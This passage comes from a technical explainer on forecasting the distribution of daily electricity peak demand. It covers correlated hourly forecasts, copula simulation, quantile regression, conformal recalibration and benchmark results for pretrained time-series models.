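The hourly forecasts also set an upper limit, because the chance that the peak exceeds x can't be more than the sum of the hourly chances. Suppose demand has a 10% chance of exceeding 41,000 MW at 6 p.m., a 10% chance at 7 p.m. and almost none at other times. The peak's chance of exceeding 41,000 MW is then between 10%, if the two hours always exceed that level together, and 20%, if they never do. More detailed hourly quantiles wouldn't narrow that range, because they contain no information about how demand in different hours moves together.

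### Two hours with equal forecasts

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for two hours, X and Y, whose forecasts are normal with the same mean and the same standard deviation s. Let r be the correlation between them. The higher of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

The average has the common mean. The difference X − Y is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s√(2(1 − r)), and the mean absolute value of such a variable is its standard deviation times √(2/π). Half of that is the amount by which the expected maximum exceeds the common mean:

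s × √((1 − r)/π).

Finch (2019), in *Moments of Maximum*, gives this result and longer formulas for up to five variables. With s = 1,000 MW, the peak compares with the common mean as follows:

| Correlation between the hours | Expected peak | 0.9 quantile of the peak | Chance that the peak exceeds the hourly 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +564 MW | +1,632 MW | 19% |
| 0.9 | +178 MW | +1,440 MW | 13% |
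| 1 | 0 | +1,282 MW | 10% |

Correlation between the hours also widens the distribution of the peak, from a standard deviation of 826 MW if the hours are independent to 984 MW at a correlation of 0.9. A forecaster who wrongly treats the hours as independent therefore gets a distribution that is too high and too narrow.

The error grows with more hours. For three hours with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours and 0.81 between the outer two, Finch's formula gives an expected peak 301 MW above the common mean. For five independent hours, the expected peak is 1,163 MW above it.

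The effect shrinks quickly if one hour's mean is well above the others. Clark's formula, which *Simulation paradoxes related to a fractional Brownian motion with small Hurst index* (2016) uses for a different problem, gives the expected maximum of two normal variables with unequal means. If the second hour's mean is 500 MW lower and the correlation is 0.9, the expected peak is only about 30 MW above the higher mean. If it is 1,000 MW lower, the difference is about 2 MW. The shortcut therefore causes very little error on days with a sharp evening peak and the most error on days when demand stays near its peak for several hours.

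The shift also matters less, relative to the total uncertainty, as the lead time grows. An error in the day's temperature raises or lowers demand in neighbouring hours by similar amounts, so it mostly cancels in X − Y. In the invented system, errors from sources other than temperature have a standard deviation of 600 MW. If these errors have a correlation of 0.5 between two hours with equal means, and both hours share the temperature error fully, the expected peak is 239 MW above the common mean at every lead time. That is 31% of the total standard deviation on day 1 but only 11% on day 30. In practice, the shape of the day's demand also becomes harder to forecast at longer lead times, for instance because storm timing is less certain, so the shift would probably grow somewhat.

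Recent models still leave out the dependence between hours. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) presents a neural network that forecasts quantiles for each of the next 24, 48 or 168 hours. Its joint distribution for the whole period is the product of the hourly distributions, which treats the hours as independent given the inputs. Those inputs can't include the errors in the weather forecast, which affect many hours at once. The hourly quantiles may still be good, but drawing each hour separately from them would overstate the peak.

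Forecast bands have a similar problem, because separate bands for each half-hour don't determine the probability that the whole day stays inside them. If each of 48 half-hours has a 95% chance of staying inside its band and the half-hours are independent, that probability is only 9%. Real half-hours are strongly dependent, so the true figure is higher. Yao (2021), in *Day-ahead probabilistic forecasting for French half-hourly electricity loads*, built bands for the whole daily curve. They contained the full day's path 95.5% of the time, compared with 31.9% to 90.7% for the alternatives tested. The highest point of such a band is a cautious upper limit for the peak, since a path inside the band can't peak above it. It isn't the corresponding quantile of the peak, because a path can also leave the band at times that don't affect the peak, such as 4 a.m.

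### Simulating whole days

The remedy is to simulate complete days and take the maximum of each. One way to do this is with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one while leaving each of them unchanged. With the common Gaussian copula, the steps are:

1. For each past day and hour, find the quantile level at which demand came out in that hour's forecast distribution. Demand equal to the forecast 0.8 quantile gives 0.8.
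2. Convert each level to the matching value of a standard normal variable, so that 0.8 becomes 0.84.
3. Calculate the correlations of these values between all pairs of hours.
4. Draw a random set of 24 normal values with those correlations, and convert them back to quantile levels.
5. Read off the demand at each level from the new day's hourly forecasts. This gives one possible path for the day.
6. Take the highest value on the path.
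7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 a thousand times or more, sort the peaks and read off their quantiles.

*From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2022), which applies the method to hourly electricity prices, points out that 24 hours require 276 correlations. A year of data is too little to estimate that many well, so forecasters often simplify the correlation matrix. In *Joint Stochastic Model for Electric Load, Solar and Wind Power*, Carmona and Yang (2022) modelled eight zones of the Texas grid over 24 hours, or 192 variables. After accounting for the other hours, they found direct links mainly between neighbouring hours, with weaker ones between hours two apart. They then simulated 1,000 paths for a day in May 2018. To get the system peak from such paths, a forecaster has to add up the zones at each hour within each path and then take the maximum. The zones peak at different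 times, so adding their separate peaks would give too high a figure.

To forecast the peak of net load, the paths also have to include wind and solar output. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (2024) uses a single correlation matrix covering all combinations of renewable site and time step, so that each scenario is consistent across sites and over time.

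A second method, the Schaake shuffle, takes the dependence between hours from past forecast errors and needs no correlation matrix. The forecaster draws one value from each hour's distribution for every past day, then arranges each hour's values in the same rank order as that hour's errors on those days. If 12 March had the third-highest error at 6 p.m. and the fifth-highest at 7 p.m., one path gets the third-highest value for 6 p.m. and the fifth-highest for 7 p.m.

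The same hourly forecasts can give different distributions of the daily peak, depending on how the errors in different hours are related. Suppose the forecast for 6 p.m. is three equally likely values, 39,000, 40,000 and 41,000 MW, and the forecast for 7 p.m. is 38,900, 40,100 and 41,300 MW, also equally likely. If the lowest values occur together, the middle values together and the highest together, the possible peaks are 39,000, 40,100 and 41,300 MW, with a median of 40,100 MW. If instead the highest value in each hour occurs with the lowest in the other, the possible peaks are 40,100, 41,000 and 41,300 MW, with a median of 41,000 MW.

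Weather ensembles supply much of the dependence between hours without either method, because each member is a consistent sequence of hours. The demand model's errors are also dependent across hours, so forecasters who add past errors to each member's demand should use the errors from a whole past day together rather than draw each hour's error separately. Over several weeks, dependence between days also matters, particularly for maintenance.

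The Gaussian copula makes joint extremes too rare when very high values in different hours tend to occur together. Jeschke, Faulwasser and Fried (2025), in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting of Residential Loads*, found such dependence in the half-hourly demand of households around Sydney. They used vine copulas, which build the joint distribution from pairs of variables and allow a different type of dependence for each pair. They fitted the model to 156 winter working days and tested whether simulated days differed from real ones on five features, including the daily maximum. The average p-value over 100 runs was 0.4, so the test found no clear difference.

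This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the simulated days came from a model fitted to the same real days, and single households behave much more erratically than a national grid. Jeschke and colleagues also split the day into five blocks and treated them as independent. This matters little if the peak always falls in the 4 to 10 p.m. block, but it would distort the simulated peak on days when the highest demand could come in either the morning or the evening.

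### Tests of direct and hourly models

Amara-Ouali, Fasiolo and colleagues (2021), in *Daily peak electrical load forecasting with a multi-resolution approach*, compared three designs on British national demand from July 2011 to June 2016:

- **Half-hourly.** The model forecasts all 48 half-hours from the temperature, the calendar and demand at the same time on the previous day. The highest of the 48 forecasts is the peak forecast.
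- **Daily.** The model forecasts the peak directly from daily summaries, such as the maximum and minimum temperature and the previous day's peak.
- **Multi-resolution.** The model forecasts the peak directly, but its inputs include all 48 temperatures of the day and all 48 demand values of the day before.

The additive version of the multi-resolution model estimates the effect of each temperature at each time of day as a smooth surface, then sums the effects over the 48 half-hours. Warmth at 6 p.m. can therefore affect the peak differently from warmth at 6 a.m., and the modeller does not have to choose in advance which hours matter.

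Amara-Ouali and colleagues used a rolling test. They fitted each model to the data up to a certain date, forecast the following month one day ahead, added that month to the data and fitted the model again. The average percentage errors for the last year, from July 2015 to June 2016, were:

| Type of model | Half-hourly | Daily | Multi-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, normal errors | 2.43% | 2.26% | 1.42% |
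| Additive, heavy-tailed errors | not tested | 1.92% | 1.41% |
| Neural network | 1.47% | 2.11% | 1.56% |

Repeating the previous day's peak gave an error of 4.38%. A multi-resolution additive model with the extreme value distribution, which theory recommends for maxima, gave an error of 1.52%.

The multi-resolution additive model was clearly better than the other two additive models, but the difference between its 1.41% and the half-hourly neural network's 1.47% was not statistically significant. Amara-Ouali and colleagues prefer the additive model because operators can see and adjust its separate parts. It also processes 1/48 as many rows of data as a half-hourly model.

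The test is a limited guide to the full range of 1 to 60 days because it evaluated single values rather than distributions, and only one day ahead, when the previous day's demand is a strong input. The models used temperatures recorded at weather stations, so an operator relying on temperature forecasts would have had larger errors. The half-hourly models also took the maximum of 48 point forecasts, which tends to be too low. Simulated paths would have removed that bias, and the half-hourly design might then have performed best.

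The BigDEAL Challenge, a forecasting competition held in late 2022, also suggests that skill at forecasting hourly demand doesn't fully carry over to forecasting peaks. *Electricity Load and Peak Forecasting* (Rubattu, Maroni and Corani, 2023) describes one team's entry and gives the rankings. In the qualifying round, the team with the best hourly forecasts did not make the top ten for the size of the daily peak. Rubattu and colleagues came eighth for hourly demand but third for both the size and the hour of the peak.

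In the final round, which used day-ahead temperature forecasts for three US utilities, their average peak errors were between 4.8% and 5.5%. These utilities were far smaller than a national grid, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the British ones. Rubattu and colleagues also forecast demand in blocks of 2 to 12 hours and adjusted all the forecasts so that they added up. This reduced the error of the peak's distribution by 4 to 5% but hardly changed the single-value forecasts. The hourly distributions were still too wide, since their 90% intervals contained more than 98% of the outcomes.

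### The hour of the peak

In Britain, the hour of the peak is harder to forecast in summer than in winter. Winter demand reliably peaks in the evening, when lighting, heating and cooking coincide. Summer demand is flatter, and on some days the morning and evening peaks are almost equal, so a small error in forecasting either one can move the forecast peak by many hours. The best of Amara-Ouali and colleagues' models predicted the time of the peak to within two half-hours on 83.5% of days, compared with 79.4% for repeating the previous day's time.

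When a day has two possible peak times, the usual error measures can favour a forecast between them. If the peak is equally likely to come at 10 a.m. or 6 p.m., a forecast of 2 p.m. has a lower average squared error than a forecast of either time, even though the peak will not occur at 2 p.m. The multi-resolution neural network, which had the lowest timing errors, sometimes gave such forecasts. Amara-Ouali and colleagues therefore also measured how far demand at the forecast time was below the actual peak, and the half-hourly models did best on that measure. Forecasting a probability for each half-hour avoids the problem because it can show both possible times.

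The highest hourly median is also most misleading on days with two peaks. The morning and evening peaks are further apart than neighbouring hours, so their forecast errors are probably less correlated. If both peaks have the same mean and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, the expected daily maximum is 399 MW above that mean at a correlation of 0.5, more than twice the difference at 0.9.

Models built to predict the hour of the peak can help. Shukla (2023), in *Short Term Peak Timing Forecasting*, tested two such models on a medium-sized US utility and on ISO New England's system. Both models improved on the peak hours taken from a leading hourly model, by 12 to 16% overall and by 25 to 53% on days with very high demand. Rooftop solar has since made the peak hour depend more on cloud cover in places such as New England, so forecasters need to re-estimate such models regularly.

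### Combining peak and half-hourly distributions

A forecaster who has both a half-hourly model and a direct model of the peak doesn't have to choose between them. Gilbert, Browell and Stephen (2022), in *Probabilistic load forecasting for the low voltage network*, combine them in a method they call forecast fusion. For each half-hour h,

fused F_h(x) = (1 − w_h) × half-hourly F_h(x) + w_h × peak F(x),

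where w_h is the forecast probability that the day's peak falls in that half-hour. Suppose demand at 6 p.m. has a 10% chance of exceeding 41,000 MW according to the half-hourly forecast, the daily peak has a 30% chance, and the peak has a 30% chance of falling at 6 p.m. The fused chance for 6 p.m. is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. At 4 a.m., where w_h is close to zero, the forecast stays as it was.

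To get the weights, Gilbert and colleagues model the chance that the peak falls in each half-hour, given that it did not fall in an earlier one. Multiplying each chance by the probability that the peak did not fall earlier gives 48 probabilities that add up to 1.

They tested the method one day ahead on 742 London smart meters from 2013, which they grouped into an imaginary local network. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole distribution, so lower is better. In the half-hours when the peak occurred, fusion lowered the CRPS by 6 to 9% compared with an advanced half-hourly model. Over all half-hours, it lowered the CRPS by at most 0.4%. A method aimed at the peaks was needed because, for the whole network, the advanced model was 10% better than a simple model over all half-hours but less than 2% better at the peaks.

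Selecting the peak half-hours after the event favours any method that raises its forecasts, because demand turned out to be high at those times. The unchanged overall score is therefore important, since it shows that raising the forecasts did not make them worse at other times. The formula is also approximate, because it assumes that the half-hourly forecast applies only to days when the peak falls at some other time, whereas an ordinary forecast covers all days. For single households, the upper tail went from slightly too narrow to slightly too wide.

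Fusion improves the distribution for each half-hour, but it takes the distribution of the daily peak as an input from the direct model. The probabilities for the peak's timing can improve that distribution too. Yu and Tang (2025), in *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema*, built a distribution for PJM's daily peak from PJM's own hourly forecasts, using data from 2022 and 2023. For each hour of the coming day, their model gives the distribution the peak would have if it fell in that hour. In 2024, the mean of the distribution had an average error of 2,814 MW. Yu and Tang report this as 1.84% of the year's highest demand, but it would be 2.6% of a 110,000 MW daily peak.

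They did not model the timing and treated every hour as if the peak were certain to fall in it, which they describe as assuming the worst case. This leaves 24 different distributions for a single daily peak. Weighting each one by the probability that the peak falls in that hour, and adding them up, would give one distribution for the day:

P(peak ≤ x) = sum over h of P(peak falls in hour h) × P(peak ≤ x, given that it falls in hour h).

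## Models that predict quantiles directly

A forecaster who needs only the size of the daily peak can skip the simulated days and fit the peak's quantiles to past data, a method called quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates the average peak for a given temperature and type of day, while quantile regression estimates the value that the peak stays at or below on, say, nine such days out of ten. It does not assume that the peaks follow a normal distribution or any other particular distribution.

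### The algorithm

The forecaster needs a list of quantile levels, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a record of past days with each day's peak and the information available beforehand. The steps are:

1. Choose a type of function that turns the inputs, such as temperature and weekday, into a figure in MW. Its coefficients are still open.
2. For one quantile level, find the coefficients that give the lowest total pinball loss over the past days.
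3. Repeat step 2 for every other level.
4. Put the new day's inputs into each function. The results are the quantiles of its peak.

For each combination of inputs, the average pinball loss is lowest at the true quantile. If the fitted 0.9 quantile is too low on days with a forecast of 34 °C, raising the function there would lower the total loss. Fitting can make that change only if the function can rise at 34 °C without rising everywhere else, which depends on the choice made in step 1.

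### Straight lines, curves, trees and networks

The linear form gives each input one coefficient. Suppose a fit to the invented system's hot days, with temperature T in °C, gives

- median = 40,000 + 500 × (T − 30),
- 0.9 quantile = 41,000 + 650 × (T − 30).

At 30 °C, the 0.9 quantile is 1,000 MW above the median. At 34 °C, the median is 42,000 MW and the 0.9 quantile is 43,600 MW, a gap of 1,600 MW. The gap can widen in hot weather because each quantile has its own slope, whereas ordinary regression with a fixed error distribution would keep it constant.

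A quantile model can use a point forecast from another source as its only input. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (2025) calculates each quantile as a + b × point forecast, with separate coefficients for each quantile level and hour. An operator with an archive of single-value peak forecasts could turn them into quantiles the same way, fitting each lead time separately.

In *Forecast of Electric Power Consumed by Public Buildings*, Perna, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026) used linear quantile regression to forecast the electricity use of a care home, a research facility and a clinic in Rome up to 24 hours ahead. Their 80% intervals contained between 78% and 89% of the outcomes. Because the linear form can't capture curved responses, they selected the inputs carefully and fitted working days separately from other days. A single straight line can't fit a whole grid's demand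 over a whole year, because demand has a U-shaped response to temperature.

Additive quantile regression replaces the straight lines with smooth curves. Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues developed a method for this with researchers at the French utility EDF, who needed probabilistic demand forecasts (*Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*, 2017). The pinball loss has a sharp corner where the forecast equals the outcome, so the fastest fitting methods don't work on it. The software for the method, described in *qgam* (2020), therefore uses a slightly rounded version of the loss and automatically chooses how closely the curves follow the data.

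*Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) uses a variant that requires less computation. It first fits an additive model of the mean, then fits linear quantile regressions to that model's errors. A Kalman filter can then adapt the mean to changes in demand by revising the coefficients slightly after each new observation.

Boosted trees build the function from many small decision trees. Each tree sorts past days into groups, such as hot working days, and shifts the forecast for each group. For the 0.9 quantile, the pinball loss gives days with peaks above the current forecast a weight of 0.9 in raising it, and days with peaks below a weight of 0.1 in lowering it. The two effects balance when one day in ten in the group has a peak above the forecast.

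Trees find interactions between inputs automatically, and *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) lists several energy forecasting competitions whose winning entries used boosted trees. But a tree gives every day in a group the same value, so on a day of record heat, such as 2 July 2026 in the PJM region, it would forecast much the same demand as for the hottest days in its training data. An additive model would instead extend its curve, which could also be wrong if demand saturates.

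A neural network usually has one output for each quantile level, and training minimises the sum of their pinball losses. The outputs share most of the network, including the features it learns from the data. Neural networks need many examples, and a power system has only 365 daily peaks a year, so researchers mostly train the networks on hourly demand or on many regions together.

### An additive model for the daily peak

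For one quantile level and a lead time of k days, a reasonable additive model is

quantile = weekday + season + temperature(T, k) + r(k) × latest departure + b × average departure + width(k).

- **Weekday** is a constant for each day of the week, with further constants for holidays.
- **Season** is a smooth curve over the year that joins up at New Year.
- **Temperature** is a smooth surface. T is the forecast temperature for the target day, and the effect of a given T can change with the lead time.
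- **Latest departure** is the most recent peak minus the normal peak for its date and weekday. Its weight r(k) depends on the lead time.
- **Average departure** is the same quantity averaged over the past four weeks, which picks up growth in demand.
- **Width** is a smooth curve that is close to zero for the median. It rises with lead time for the 0.9 quantile and falls for the 0.1 quantile.

The forecaster refits all the terms for each quantile level. The temperature surface should be steep for day 1 and almost flat for day 30. To estimate this change, the forecaster has to train on archived weather forecasts issued k days ahead, as Bonanno and Collino did for Milan, rather than on observed temperatures.

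Yesterday's peak is a strong input for tomorrow and nearly useless for next month. Suppose departures from normal have a standard deviation of 2,000 MW and a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, and that they fade by the same factor each day. The best weight on the latest departure is then 0.8 to the power k. If the latest peak was 2,000 MW above normal, the forecast changes as follows:

| Lead time | Weight | Addition to the forecast | Remaining standard deviation |
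|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.80 | 1,600 MW | 1,200 MW |
| 3 days | 0.51 | 1,020 MW | 1,720 MW |
| 7 days | 0.21 | 420 MW | 1,960 MW |
| 14 days | 0.04 | 90 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 30 days | 0.001 | 2 MW | 2,000 MW |

Most of a departure is caused by a spell of weather and disappears when the spell ends. A new data centre has a lasting effect on demand, which the four-week average will come to include. In the full model, r(k) would be smaller than in the table even on day 1, because the temperature forecast already provides much of the same information.

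### One model for each lead time, or one for all

A forecaster could fit a separate model for each lead time. With nine quantile levels and 60 lead times, that makes 540 functions. Each can have a different relationship to its inputs, but each also has its own random errors. The day-13 model might give a higher 0.9 quantile than the day-12 model only because of these errors, and the forecast for a given date would then jump from one morning to the next.

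A single model with lead time as an input avoids most of these jumps, because its terms change smoothly with k. It also estimates the weekday and seasonal effects once, from all the data. Five years of records give it about 110,000 rows, one for each combination of target date and lead time, but these contain only about 1,825 different peaks. A forecaster who sets rows aside for testing has to keep all 60 rows for a date together, or the test will include peaks from the training data.

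Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, tested both designs on hourly demand in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, up to 96 hours ahead. Their boosted-tree method, which used a separate model for each hour ahead, was the best of ten methods for the first hour. A Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, was the best at long lead times. It predicted all 96 hours at once. The two methods also differ in many other ways, so the result is only weak evidence for a shared model.

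As a compromise, the additive model above shares the weekday and seasonal terms across lead times but lets the effects of temperature and recent demand vary. It assumes that a Sunday lowers the peak by the same amount whether it is 2 or 50 days ahead, which seems safe.

### Quantiles that cross

When each quantile is fitted separately, the quantiles can cross, so that a higher one falls below a lower one. In the linear example, the 0.9 quantile has a steeper slope than the median, and the two lines cross at about 23 °C. At 20 °C, the median is 35,000 MW and the 0.9 quantile is 34,500 MW. The peak can't have a 90% chance of staying below 34,500 MW and only a 50% chance of staying below 35,000 MW. Crossing is most common where data are scarce or the levels are close together, such as 0.98 and 0.99.

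The simplest fix is to sort the values, which makes 34,500 MW the median and 35,000 MW the 0.9 quantile. Sorting two crossed quantiles lowers their combined pinball loss by the difference between their levels times the gap between their values, here 0.4 × 500 = 200, whatever the actual peak. If the peak is 36,000 MW, the combined loss falls from 500 + 1,350 to 750 + 900. But sorting doesn't correct the cause of the crossing. Both lines were fitted to hot days, and at 20 °C both are probably far too low.

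Another way to prevent quantiles from crossing is to fit all levels together under a constraint. A network can output the lowest quantile and the step up from each level to the next, using a final operation such as an exponential to make every step positive. The quantiles then can't cross for any inputs.

Some networks take the quantile level as an input, so they can predict any quantile. Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues (2024) trained two such networks in *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand*. For each training example, they drew a random level between 0 and 1, gave it to the network with the past week of demand, and adjusted the network to reduce the pinball loss at that level. The pinball loss averaged evenly over all levels is half the CRPS, so this training directly targets the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution. The training does not prevent quantiles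 from crossing, and sorting the outputs noticeably improved the accuracy of one of the two networks.

They tested the method by forecasting the hourly demand of 35 European countries in 2018, up to 48 hours ahead and without weather inputs. The scores below are averages over countries. The distribution score is the average pinball loss as a percentage of mean demand.

| Model | Distribution score | Average error of the median |
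|---|---|---|
| Any-quantile recurrent network | 1.72 | 2.32% |
| Any-quantile feed-forward network (N-BEATS) | 1.84 | 2.47% |
| WaveNet, best of the other networks | 2.52 | 3.39% |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.64 | 3.48% |
| Same hour one week earlier | 3.95 | 5.08% |

The new networks were clearly better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the any-quantile training, because Smyl and colleagues also used stronger network designs, combined eight copies of each, and took most of the rival networks from a software library. The printed dates of the validation data, which they used to choose settings, include the test year. Unless this is a misprint, the overlap favours the new networks.

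### Recalibration with held-out errors

A fitted 0.9 quantile often turns out to be an 0.85 quantile on new days, because the fitting follows some of the noise in the training data. Conformal prediction corrects for this with days that played no part in the fitting. For an upper quantile, the steps are:

1. Fit the 0.9 quantile to part of the data and forecast the n remaining days.
2. For each of these days, subtract the forecast quantile from the actual peak.
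3. Sort the n differences and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add it to the forecast quantile for the new day.

With 99 held-out days, the correction is the 90th smallest difference. If that is +300 MW, a forecast of 41,000 MW becomes 41,300 MW. For an interval between two quantiles, the method measures how far each peak fell outside the interval, with negative values for peaks inside it. It then moves both ends by the same amount. Statisticians call this method conformalized quantile regression.

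The corrected quantile has at least a 90% chance of covering the new peak, however poor the original model is. This requires only that the held-out days and the new day be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their differences is equally likely. The new day's difference is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage over all days. Coverage could be 95% on four fifths of the days and 70% on the hottest fifth and still average 90%, but it would then be too low on the days that matter most to the operator. Separate corrections for hot and mild days would help, but each would be estimated from fewer examples.

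Electricity demand also violates the condition itself, because a trend makes new days differ from old ones. If the day-ahead error in the invented system has a standard deviation of 780 MW, and the model has missed 600 MW of demand growth since the held-out period, the chance of a peak above the corrected 0.9 quantile is about 30% instead of 10%.

Serial dependence reduces the information in the held-out days. If daily errors have a correlation of 0.8 from one day to the next, the average error over 90 consecutive days is about as precise as an average over 10 independent days. A correction estimated from one hot summer therefore largely reflects that summer. Misses also cluster, so even if a quantile has 90% coverage over the year, demand might exceed it on several days of the same heat wave.

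One remedy is to keep adjusting the correction. The forecaster could raise it by 90 MW after each day when the peak is above the forecast 0.9 quantile and lower it by 10 MW after each day when the peak is not. The changes balance when one peak in ten is above the quantile, even if demand has a trend. This works best at short range. For a forecast 30 days ahead, the latest error available comes from a forecast issued about a month ago, and the season has changed since then.

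*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* uses a related method, isotonic regression, to relabel the quantile levels according to past frequencies. If 90% of past peaks were below the nominal 0.95 quantile, the method treats it as the 0.9 quantile. The paper reports that its 90% intervals contained 89.8% to 90.4% of outcomes at horizons of 24, 48 and 168 hours. Part of its text is garbled, so its figures deserve less weight than those of the other tests.

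### Why ordinary regression under-forecasts annual peaks

*Quantile Regression for Peak Demand Forecasting* (Gibbons and Faruqui, The Brattle Group, 2014) compared ordinary and quantile regression on the annual peaks of 32 utility zones. Ordinary regression under-forecast the peaks by nearly 5% on average.

Ordinary regression under-forecasts the annual peak because of selection. The peak day is the one on which demand turned out highest, so it tends to combine extreme weather with a large upward shock that the model's inputs don't explain. The regression accounts for the weather but sets the shock to its average of zero. Suppose the invented system has ten equally hot days a year, each with an expected peak of 40,000 MW and an independent error with a standard deviation of 600 MW. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, or about 920 MW, so a regression with perfect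 weather data would under-forecast the annual peak by 2.3%. If the standard deviation were 3% of demand instead of 1.5%, the shortfall would be 4.6%, close to the one Gibbons and Faruqui found.

To correct this, they fitted the coefficients to every day of the year but chose the quantile level from the annual peak days alone. In the example, an excess of 1.54 standard deviations corresponds to a level of about 0.94. Across the 32 zones, this removed the bias and cut the average absolute error by 43%. Their 95% intervals contained 95% of the peaks in the data used for fitting but only 87% in new data, so the intervals were too narrow for forecasting.

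The 5% bias reappears when someone uses the highest of 60 daily median forecasts as the forecast for the highest peak of the next 60 days. It doesn't affect a forecast for one day chosen in advance.

### An upper bound for Tokyo's next-day peak

Elamin and Fukushige (2018), in *Quantile regression model for peak load demand forecasting*, used quantile regression to look for a level that the next day's peak would never exceed. They fitted a linear model to the logarithm of the daily peak in Tokyo Electric's area from 2012 to 2014. Its inputs were the previous day's peak, the previous day's maximum temperature and its square, and indicators for Saturdays, Sundays, Mondays and the Tuesdays after holiday Mondays.

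Quantile regression can't estimate the 1.00 quantile, because any sufficiently high value has the same loss above the line. Elamin and Fukushige therefore assumed that the upper tail has the shape of a triangle, whose density falls in a straight line to zero at the bound. The distance from the bound to the 0.97 quantile is then √3 times the distance to the 0.99 quantile, since the area of the tail grows with the square of its length. This gives

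bound = 0.99 quantile + 1.37 × (0.99 quantile − 0.97 quantile).

If these quantiles are 42,500 and 42,000 MW, the bound is about 43,200 MW.

In 2015, the peak never exceeded the bound, but the bound was 16.94% above actual demand on average. For a 40,000 MW peak, that is almost 6,800 MW of extra capacity. Demand would have exceeded a correct 0.99 quantile on only three or four days of the year. Much of the excess is probably because the model used the previous day's temperature and no weather forecast for the day itself. One year without a failure can't show that demand will never exceed the bound, and the triangular tail is an assumption about values that rarely appear in the data.

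### Pretrained models on distribution grids

Since about 2024, forecasters have also been able to use time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of data from many fields, including artificial series. These models can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Chronos-2, which did best in most of the 2026 tests, also accepts weather forecasts and calendar data and outputs quantiles from 0.01 to 0.99.

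*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models on 200 low-voltage feeders in Baden-Württemberg. A feeder is a cable that supplies a few dozen homes. Each forecast covered the next four days in 15-minute steps, and the test ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Five of the six baselines trained on the previous year's data from 160 of the feeders. The pinball loss below combines the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, which should have 90% of the outcomes between them. All figures are medians over the feeders.

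| Model | Average error | Pinball loss | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 3.84 kW | 0.555 kW | 90% |
| TabPFN-TS (pretrained) | 4.14 kW | 0.577 kW | 93% |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 4.11 kW | 0.875 kW | 62% |
| Boosted trees with recent load | 4.18 kW | 0.622 kW | 81% |
| Boosted trees without recent load | 5.02 kW | 0.711 kW | 83% |
| Simple neural network | 4.67 kW | 0.724 kW | 92% |
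| PatchTST (Transformer) | 5.58 kW | 0.901 kW | 81% |
| Temporal fusion transformer | 5.77 kW | 0.940 kW | 80% |
| Same weekday in the past four weeks | 5.32 kW | 1.083 kW | 58% |

Chronos-2's pinball loss was 11% lower than that of the best boosted trees, and its intervals were almost perfectly calibrated. The older Chronos-Bolt had a good central forecast, but its intervals were much too narrow. They could have been widened using its errors on held-out data. Without weather data, Chronos-2's average error rose by 25% and its pinball loss by 12%. The weather inputs were forecasts made only one to three hours ahead, even when the models were predicting demand for the fourth day, so all the models that used them would do worse in practice.

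Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, forecast one day ahead for 115 Swiss postcode areas and for 387 substations and 485 feeders in Britain. The errors over all half-hours, relative to each series' recent high demand, were:

| Model | Postcode areas | Substations | Feeders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.094 |
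| Chronos-Bolt | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Average of the past 7 days | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.091 |
| Average of the past 4 weeks | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.096 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 0.080 | 0.098 | 0.115 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.081 | 0.098 | 0.117 |

Chronos-2 was clearly best for the postcode areas, but for substations and feeders it did no better overall than a seven-day average. When demand was high, it was best at all three levels. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used its 0.65 or 0.70 quantile as the forecast instead of the median. This choice favours periods of high demand, much as Gibbons and Faruqui's higher quantile favoured annual peaks.

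The boosted trees were a weak baseline in this test. They trained on only 90 days of data, often from a different season, so models trained on winter data were used to forecast the following autumn. They did worse than a seven-day average, which suggests a problem with the training data more than with the method.

### Tests on system-wide demand

The results for whole systems are less favourable to pretrained models. Hertel and colleagues tested forecasts for the entire TransnetBW transmission area in Baden-Württemberg in 2024 and 2025. The best model was a standard Transformer that they retrained every month on data going back to 2015. Its error was 8.3% lower than that of the best method of any other type. Chronos-2 was the most accurate model two to six hours ahead but clearly worse over the full 96 hours.

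Chronos-2's largest errors came around holidays. It predicted Ascension Day 2024 correctly but not the long weekend that followed, and its forecasts for the days before Christmas were too high. Adding inputs for school holidays and long weekends lowered its average error to 180 MW, which was still higher than the errors of the networks trained on the area's own data. One likely reason is that it can take in at most 8,192 past values, or 341 days of hourly data, which is too short to include the same holiday a year earlier.

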